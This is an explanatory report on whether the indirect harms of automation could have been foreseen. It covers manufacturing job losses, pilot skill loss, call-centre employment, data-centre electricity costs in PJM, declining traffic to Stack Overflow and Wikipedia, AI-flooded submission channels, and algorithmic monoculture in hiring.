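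The table covers one harm, the loss of jobs and wages in a few manufacturing regions. Each cell gives a judgement for 1965 and then for 1985.

| Method | Was the knowledge available? | Would it have produced the chain? | Would it have stood out? | Could anyone have acted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public assessment | Partly / yes | Partly / yes | No / yes | Congress, at both dates |
| Scenarios | Partly / yes | Possibly / probably | No / perhaps | States could prepare |
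| Futures wheel | Partly / yes | Yes / yes | No / no | Nobody in particular |
| Role-play | Partly / yes | Yes, with a local shopkeeper in the room | Perhaps / probably | Employers and unions |
| Modelling | No / partly | No / direct losses only | No / yes | Congress |
| Expert forecast | Partly / yes | No / only if asked about regions | No / perhaps | Congress |
| Monitoring | No / partly | Job losses, but not their cause | No / not among other closures | Congress, but late |

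The main failure in 1985 was that Congress did little to help workers displaced by robots, although it had the power to help and a report that named the regions at risk. Since 1962 it had offered aid to workers who lost their jobs to imports, but those who lost their jobs to robots generally didn't qualify.

Loss of skill was easier to foresee. Norman Mackworth had shown by 1950 that people watching for rare signals soon start to miss them, and psychologists had long known that unused knowledge fades. If someone in 1965 had run a role-play in which the autopilot failed and a tired pilot took over, it could have led them to much of Bainbridge's argument. By 1985 that argument was available in a five-page paper. Airlines and regulators could have acted on it, but the US aviation regulator didn't issue its general advice to let pilots fly by hand more often until 2013.

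The political effect would have been much harder to foresee. A group in 1985 could have predicted that robots would lead to plant closures and that the closures would anger voters, but it would have had little basis for saying which party would gain. Many people at the time would probably have guessed a party of the left, because laid-off factory workers had strong unions and a history of voting that way.

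### Why job-loss forecasts failed and Bainbridge's didn't

People who forecast mass unemployment usually worked out which jobs machines could do and subtracted them from the total. Keynes warned of "technological unemployment" around 1930, and Acemoglu and Restrepo quote the economist Wassily Leontief, who doubted half a century later that new industries could employ everyone who wanted a job. This calculation includes only the first term of the equation above.

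Cash machines reduced the number of tellers each bank branch needed, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. According to the economist James Bessen, the average urban branch in the United States needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, a cut of 35%, while the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Together, these changes imply that the number of urban tellers fell by only about 7% (0.65 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93). Anyone could have foreseen that a cash machine would do a teller's work, but foreseeing the new branches took some knowledge of banking.

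A forecast of total employment also has to account for every industry, interest rates, taxes and jobs that don't exist yet. Bainbridge's forecast concerned one person in one control room, and decades of experiments supported its main premise, that people forget what they don't practise. New bank branches offset the teller jobs lost to cash machines, but nothing in a control room automatically offsets forgetting, so someone has to decide to pay for training.

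Bainbridge is also a favorable example, because her forecast is famous for having come true. Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) argued that managers would use machines to take the skill out of work in general. Some jobs did come to require less skill, including those of the machine-tool operators the office interviewed, but employers' demand for educated workers rose over the following decades. Forecasts of skill loss across the whole economy seem to fail for the same reason as forecasts of job loss.

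The failure of past forecasts of mass unemployment is weak evidence that AI won't cause it. Those forecasts failed mainly because earlier machines left people plenty of other tasks to move to, which would no longer be true if an AI could also do nearly all of those tasks.

### Call centres

Call centres are a current test of such forecasts. Frey and Osborne put the probability of automation at 99% for telemarketers and 55% for customer service representatives, and chatbots can now handle many of the calls. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight show a fall from the year before. The decline began in rich countries.

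In the Philippines, however, contact centres and related firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of nearly 4% to 1.68 million, according to the economist JC Punongbayan in The Straits Times (*AI was supposed to kill this industry*, 2026). These figures come from the industry, which has a reason to sound confident. Its association presents AI as good for the business (Ayeng, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, 2026).

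Both reports can be right. They cover different periods and count different firms, and Revelio relies heavily on online professional profiles, which many call-centre workers may not keep up to date. Companies may also be cutting staff in expensive countries and moving some of the remaining work to cheaper ones. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes American firms hiring in cheaper countries. If work is moving this way, the Philippines could gain for several years even as the industry shrinks, until there is less work left to move.

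Neither total isolates AI's effect. Revelio's best evidence comes from middle-income countries, where call-centre jobs grew in step with other office jobs until ChatGPT came out, then stalled or fell while the others kept growing. AI could explain this, but other things changed at about the same time, and companies had hired unusually many call-centre staff during the pandemic. The Philippine industry has also cut its target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to at most 2.14 million. Punongbayan points out that the old target needed growth of 9.6% a year, which was ambitious with or without AI, and that American proposals to bring call centres back to the US may also discourage hiring.

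The harm may appear first among people who never get hired, as it did in Germany. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that the industry's revenue is still rising while its job growth slows, and *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI may be affecting American workers by slowing hiring. The Philippine government would therefore learn more from the number of first-time recruits each quarter than from total employment.

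People who leave call centres tend not to move up. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, only 10.8% of those who changed jobs went into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay was 7 to 13% higher. Half went into other service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay. Punongbayan raises a problem similar to one Bainbridge described. Recruits learn by handling simple calls, but chatbots take over those calls first, so he wants employers to pay for apprenticeships that prepare people for difficult calls.

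## Indirect effects of generative AI and the warnings before them

*Generative AI*, which produces text, images or code on request, has spread quickly since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It affects many people because someone else decided to use it. A call-centre trainee, for example, may lose the easy calls to a chatbot. Besides the shortage of memory chips, at least four chains of indirect harm are now far enough along to compare with predictions.

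| Chain | Adaptation | Shared system | Who loses | Evidence that AI is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Companies build data centres and grid operators plan for more | Power grid | Households and other customers | Strong for part of the price in one region, weak nationally |
| Public knowledge | People read AI answers instead of visiting websites | The open web | Publishers, volunteers, later readers | Fairly strong for one site, moderate for others |
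| Flooded channels | People send more applications, reports and papers | Reviewers' time | Reviewers and careful applicants | Strong in single cases, mixed for totals |
| Shared models | Organisations base decisions on the same few models | Hiring and similar markets | People the models misjudge | Little yet for generative AI |

### Data centres and electricity bills

The best evidence on electricity comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for thirteen American states and Washington, D.C. Its region includes the world's largest cluster of data centres, in northern Virginia. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available in a future year. Every station it accepts gets the same price, set by the most expensive offer PJM needs. Electricity suppliers pay these *capacity* charges and pass them on to customers.

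A little extra demand can therefore cost everyone a lot. Suppose PJM needs 100 stations and the highest bid it accepts is $10. Every station gets $10, so the total is $1,000 (the numbers are invented). If new data centres create a need for three more stations, and the highest accepted bid rises to $25, all 103 get $25 and the total is $2,575. A 3% rise in demand has raised the cost by 158%. In PJM's real auctions, the price in most of the region rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to about $270 for the following year. Since then it has repeatedly reached a price cap. S&P Global (2026) reports that the July 2026 auction hit the cap and still left a shortfall of 6,831 megawatts.

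People who argue about AI's share of the increase are often talking about different prices. Monitoring Analytics, the company that independently monitors PJM's market, found that data centres accounted for 9% of PJM's wholesale power price in the first seven months of 2026, or $10.48 per megawatt-hour. It also found that they accounted for 46% of the capacity charges in the last four auctions, or $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion (Utility Dive, 2026). These figures can both be correct because capacity is a small part of the wholesale price, which also covers the electricity itself and the transmission lines. For a household that uses 800 kilowatt-hours a month, $10.48 per megawatt-hour comes to about $8 a month, if its supplier passes on the average cost.

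The wholesale price rose by about $37 per megawatt-hour over the year, so data centres' capacity costs explain at most 28% of the rise. Data centres may be responsible for more of it, because the 9% leaves out any effect they had on the price of the electricity itself. Figures from Monitoring Analytics (2026) for the first half of the year imply that electricity accounted for about 60% of the rise in wholesale costs and capacity for about a third. Fuel prices and the weather also affect the cost of electricity, so data centres' effect on it is much harder to work out.

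The evidence on capacity is unusually good, because the monitor has the power stations' actual offers and can recalculate an auction without the data centres. According to the American Public Power Association, the monitor concluded that PJM would not have had such tight supply or high prices without data centre growth, both actual and forecast. But the recalculation keeps everything else the same, and owners might have closed more power stations if prices had stayed low. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission blames a combination of growing demand, closures and slow construction of new supply. Both accounts can be right, because when supply is this tight, removing any one of the causes might have prevented most of the increase. Their shares can therefore add up to more than 100%.

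Customers are also paying for data centres that don't exist yet. Data centres accounted for $6.5 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction, and about $6.2 billion of that was for unfinished ones, according to Utility Dive. If companies cancel them, households will have paid for capacity that nobody needed. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's electricity customers, had warned that October that losses in the data-centre business could leave other customers with the bill. A year later, state advocates and the monitor asked PJM to postpone its next auction until it took data centres out of the forecast, according to Howland's *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (2026). The monitor would prefer new data centres to wait for a connection until there is enough capacity to serve them, according to E&E News' *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM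 power prices*. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) recommends charging data centres for the costs and risks of serving them.

Outside PJM, some evidence suggests the opposite. In 2025 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that American states where demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises. A grid has large fixed costs, and new customers help to pay them. Suppose a utility has $100 million of fixed costs and sells a million megawatt-hours, so it charges $100 per megawatt-hour to cover them. If data centres add 20% to sales and need no new equipment, the charge falls to $83. If they need another $40 million of equipment, it rises to $117. The study's data end before the costs of PJM's most expensive auctions reached customers' bills, so its findings don't contradict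 the monitor's. They do show that a data centre can lower its neighbours' bills where the grid has spare capacity. Data centres also do a lot of work besides AI, and none of these figures separates the two.

### AI answers and public knowledge

Many websites depend on visits for advertising income, subscriptions or new volunteers. AI companies train their models on what those sites publish, and the models then answer questions that people used to take to the sites. A site that gets fewer visits may publish less, which leaves less for other readers and for training later models.

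The clearest case is Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared it with similar sites in Russia and China, where people had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then of little help. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to those sites. Stack Overflow had been losing questions since about 2014, but the comparison makes it hard to attribute this drop to a general loss of interest in such forums. By the end of 2025 it was getting a few thousand new questions a month, compared with roughly 200,000 at its peak.

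Some evidence suggests that Google's AI summaries reduce visits to news sites, but it isn't conclusive. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of Google searches that displayed an AI summary and in 15% of those that didn't. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of the searches that displayed one. But Google tends to show summaries for longer searches phrased as questions, which might have led to fewer clicks anyway. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, using data from more than 2,500 news sites, reported that visits from Google search fell by about a third in the year to November 2025. Google made other changes that year, so AI summaries may not explain the whole decline.

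Wikipedia has both fewer readers and higher costs. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% from the same months of 2024. It blamed AI summaries and young people's preference for video, but did not say how much each contributed. Meanwhile, AI companies' *crawlers*, programs that copy web pages in bulk, had helped to raise the bandwidth used for its images and video by 50% since January 2024. Crawlers are expensive to serve because they fetch obscure pages, which the foundation has to send from its central data centres, while popular pages are stored on cheaper servers near the reader. Bots made up 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic.

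Some sites now block crawlers or charge for access. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that sites had closed off more than a quarter of the most actively maintained sources in one large collection of web text within about a year. Archivists and academics also use such collections, so some of them lose access because of a dispute between publishers and AI companies.

Generative AI also helps beginners, who can now get a programming answer in seconds without waiting for a volunteer or being told off for asking a duplicate question. The fall in public questions is well established, but it is unclear how much knowledge the public has lost. Many of the missing questions were probably easy ones that the site had already answered. The serious loss would be of solutions to new problems, which people now work out in private chats where others can't find them.

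### Channels that effort used to protect

Employers used to learn something about applicants from the effort they put into a cover letter. Economists call this a *costly signal*, and it works only while it takes unsuitable people more effort than suitable ones. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied it on Freelancer.com, where workers write proposals for jobs. Before generative AI, employers preferred proposals tailored to the job, and the workers who wrote them did better work. The data show that both relationships weakened once the site offered an AI writing tool. Using a model of the market, Galdin and Silbert estimated that if proposals carried no information, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

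The total number of applications is less informative. LinkedIn received about 11,000 a minute in mid-2025, 45% more than a year earlier. AI tools surely contributed, but so did one-click applications and a slow job market in which people had to apply more often.

Institutions have mostly responded by closing the channel, rationing it or asking for some other proof of effort:

| Channel | Response | Effect on people who didn't use AI |
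|---|---|---|
| Short stories | The magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions for several weeks in early 2023 | Writers had to wait |
| Research grants | The US National Institutes of Health set a limit of six applications a year per researcher in 2025 | A few prolific applicants reach the limit |
| Computer-science preprints | In 2025 the main server stopped taking review articles that no journal or conference had accepted | Authors need approval elsewhere first |
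| Software bug reports | The curl project stopped paying for reports in January 2026 | Honest researchers lose the reward |
| Court filings | Some American judges require lawyers to disclose AI use | Every lawyer has to make the declaration |

The link to AI is strongest where one person read every submission. *Clarkesworld*'s editor, Neil Clarke, counted about 500 stories written by machines and 700 by people in the first three weeks of February 2023. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a free program that billions of devices use to transfer data, estimated in 2025 that a fifth of its security reports were AI-generated junk and that only about one in twenty described a real vulnerability. Volunteers spent hours checking each report. Yet that September, a researcher using AI tools sent Stenberg a list of suspected flaws that led to about 50 fixes. A ban on AI would have blocked useful reports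 like these, so the volunteers needed a way to tell them from the junk.

In science, it is harder to establish how much of the increase in papers is due to AI. Researchers at the University of Surrey counted formulaic papers based on one American health survey. Journals published about four a year between 2014 and 2021, and 190 in the first ten months of 2024. Companies that sell ready-made papers were probably involved, with or without AI. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists who seemed to have started using AI posted at least a third more preprints afterwards. The increase was largest for researchers in Asia, many of whom had been at a disadvantage writing in English. Polished prose used to be a sign of good research, but among the AI-assisted papers it was associated with a lower chance of publication.

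Lawyers have filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot invented, beginning with a New York case in which a judge imposed a $5,000 fine in June 2023. These citations are AI errors that careless lawyers passed on. The indirect harm is the extra work for courts and opposing parties, who now have to check citations they used to trust.

### A volunteer site that closed

Decompilers rebuild a video game's source code from the finished program. Archivists want the code so they can preserve old games, and players use it to find glitches or run a game on new machines. A single game could take a group of volunteers years. The website decomp.dev, which opened in 2024, kept them motivated by showing each project's progress as a percentage.

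In October 2026, the administrator of a video game reverse engineering community, who goes by Encounter, announced that the community would close. Encounter acknowledged that AI had become very good at the work. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that people were taking volunteers' unfinished projects, completing them with AI and releasing their own versions, which often barely worked. Encounter could no longer tell which projects were mainly human, and the percentages had become "a hollow numbers game".

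The causal evidence is better than for most of the larger cases because the person who decided to close the site explained why. The harm is also smaller. According to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*, the site closed its public index, so projects can continue elsewhere, and people who only want the code will get it sooner. But many of the volunteers had wanted to do the work together, and they lost something that AI can't replace by doing it faster.

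### Many decisions from a few models

If every employer screens applicants with the same software, one mistake can lead them all to reject the same person. Researchers call this reliance on one system *algorithmic monoculture*, after fields planted with a single crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that such reliance can also harm the employers, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

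Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Two firms each want to hire the one outstanding candidate in a large pool, and chance decides which firm picks first. A firm's own recruiters spot that candidate 60% of the time, and the two firms' recruiters make independent mistakes. The algorithm spots the candidate 80% of the time, but gives both firms the same ranking. Whoever misses the candidate ranks them far down the list. The table gives your firm's chance of hiring them:

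| | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **You use recruiters** | 42% | 36% |
| **You use algorithm** | 56% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each firm's chance of getting the candidate falls from 42% to 40%. With two independent 60% chances, at least one firm finds the candidate 84% of the time, compared with 80% when both rely on the algorithm. Both firms would gain if the algorithm found the candidate more than 84% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the firms' loss to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down.

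Employers could avoid the problem by using different models, but only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies built them.

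Similar errors also reduce the value of a second opinion. If N forecasters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that the errors of ten copies of one model had a correlation of about 0.68. The ten copies were therefore worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters.

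How much of this is monoculture is in dispute. Some wrong answers are tempting, and two strangers might both choose them. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same questions and found that most of the excess agreement disappeared once they allowed for how hard each question was. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a mistake that all the models share makes a question look hard. They conclude that the data can't settle which explanation is right. Their doubts are more persuasive because Raghavan and Garg helped to start this line of research, Raghavan with the theory and Garg with the study of errors.

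The best evidence from real decisions predates generative AI. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used one company, pymetrics, which scored applicants on how they played online games. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation every time. If each application had independently had the average 42% chance of rejection, only about 0.02% would have been rejected every time. In an earlier study of 108 large American firms without a common screening company, repeated rejections were about as frequent as chance would predict.

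Some people were rejected repeatedly partly because pymetrics reused a person's game results for up to 330 days, so ten applications could depend on one poor performance. Nobody in a sample of 939 applicants would have failed with all 495 models the researchers tested, but people apply for the jobs they want and can reach. The data don't show whether the repeatedly rejected people would have done the jobs well, or whether they found work elsewhere.

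In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object that monoculture needn't leave more people out of work. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without, whoever does the ranking. A shared algorithm may even make discrimination easier to find and correct. They give more weight to the loss of independent judgements and the danger that employers never try unusual candidates. Simulations by Kim and colleagues partly support them. When each of 20 firms used a randomly assigned model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews, about a fifth of applicants got none. But when each firm had one job to fill and all used the same model, those hired got jobs they liked better, because favoured applicants could choose among several offers.

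Firms can also adapt. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that they do much better if they account for competitors who see the same scores, for instance by not all interviewing the same top candidates. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of hiring. But average welfare can be high even when the same person is rejected repeatedly, and welfare in such models often means the quality of the people hired.

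### An assessor in November 2022

Someone assessing generative AI in the month ChatGPT came out could have found a published warning about every one of these chains.

**Electricity.** In July 2022 the utility Dominion Energy told developers in northern Virginia that it might not be able to connect new data centres for several years. Ireland had restricted new connections the year before. But some earlier predictions had been far too high. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted in *Forbes* that the digital economy would use half of America's electricity within a decade. In 2020 Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated that data centres' electricity use had risen by only 6% between 2010 and 2018, while the computing they did had risen by 550%. It was reasonable to expect efficiency to keep up with demand for computing. Even PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes northern Virginia,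 forecast in January 2023 that peak demand would grow by less than 1% a year.

**Public knowledge.** In 2017, Connor McMahon, Isaac Johnson and Brent Hecht used a browser extension to alter people's Google results. They found that people visited Wikipedia less when Google displayed Wikipedia's content directly, and warned that the site could lose contributors as a result. To anticipate the same risk from generative AI, an assessor only had to consider a chatbot in place of Google's fact boxes.

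**Flooded channels.** OpenAI warned in its 2020 paper on GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT, that spam, fraudulent essays and abuse of legal and government processes were limited by the need for people to write convincing text, and that language models could remove that limit. A year earlier a student, Max Weiss, had sent 1,001 computer-written comments to a US government consultation, where they made up more than half of the total. OpenAI and Weiss both treated the problem as misuse and did not discuss what happens when honest people send more because it has become easy.

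**Shared models.** Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof dates from January 2021. Hedden and Raghavan also recall a story from Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) about Kyle Behm, a job applicant whom one employer after another rejected based on the same test.

| Chain | Was the knowledge available? | Would a method have produced the chain? | Would it have stood out? | Could anyone have acted? |
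|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Partly, but not the scale of AI demand | Yes, if the assessor started from the grid | No, after earlier false alarms | PJM and its regulators, with about 20 months before the first expensive auction |
| Public knowledge | Yes | Yes, by analogy with search | To specialists | Google and AI companies, but hardly the sites |
| Flooded channels | Yes | Yes, by playing a busy editor | Only as misuse | Each institution, fairly cheaply |
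| Shared models | The theory, but little data | Yes, by modelling | To specialists | Large employers and regulators, who still can |

In most cases the warning was available but hard to pick out. In December 2021 researchers at DeepMind published one of the most careful lists of the time, covering 21 risks from language models. It included damage to creative work and environmental harm from running the models, but it did not rank the risks in a way that would have led a reader to contact an electricity regulator. The people who knew most about each shared system, such as grid planners and magazine editors, had little reason to read it.

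Flooding was probably the most useful effect to foresee, because preparing for it took little effort and the first sign came almost at once. On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow banned answers written with it because people were posting thousands that looked right but were often wrong. A funding agency that noticed this could have limited applications two years earlier than it did.

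Believing every warning would also have led to mistakes. Many people expected AI-generated fakes, a form of misuse, to disrupt the 2024 elections, but Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. Teachers feared a surge in cheating, but Stanford researchers who surveyed American high schools found that about as many students admitted to cheating in 2023 as before ChatGPT, though that covers only the first year. In February 2024 the research firm Gartner predicted that use of traditional search engines would fall by 25% by 2026 as people moved to chatbots. Google said in 2025 that its searches were still growing, but publishers lost visitors anyway because Google had begun to answer users' questions itself.
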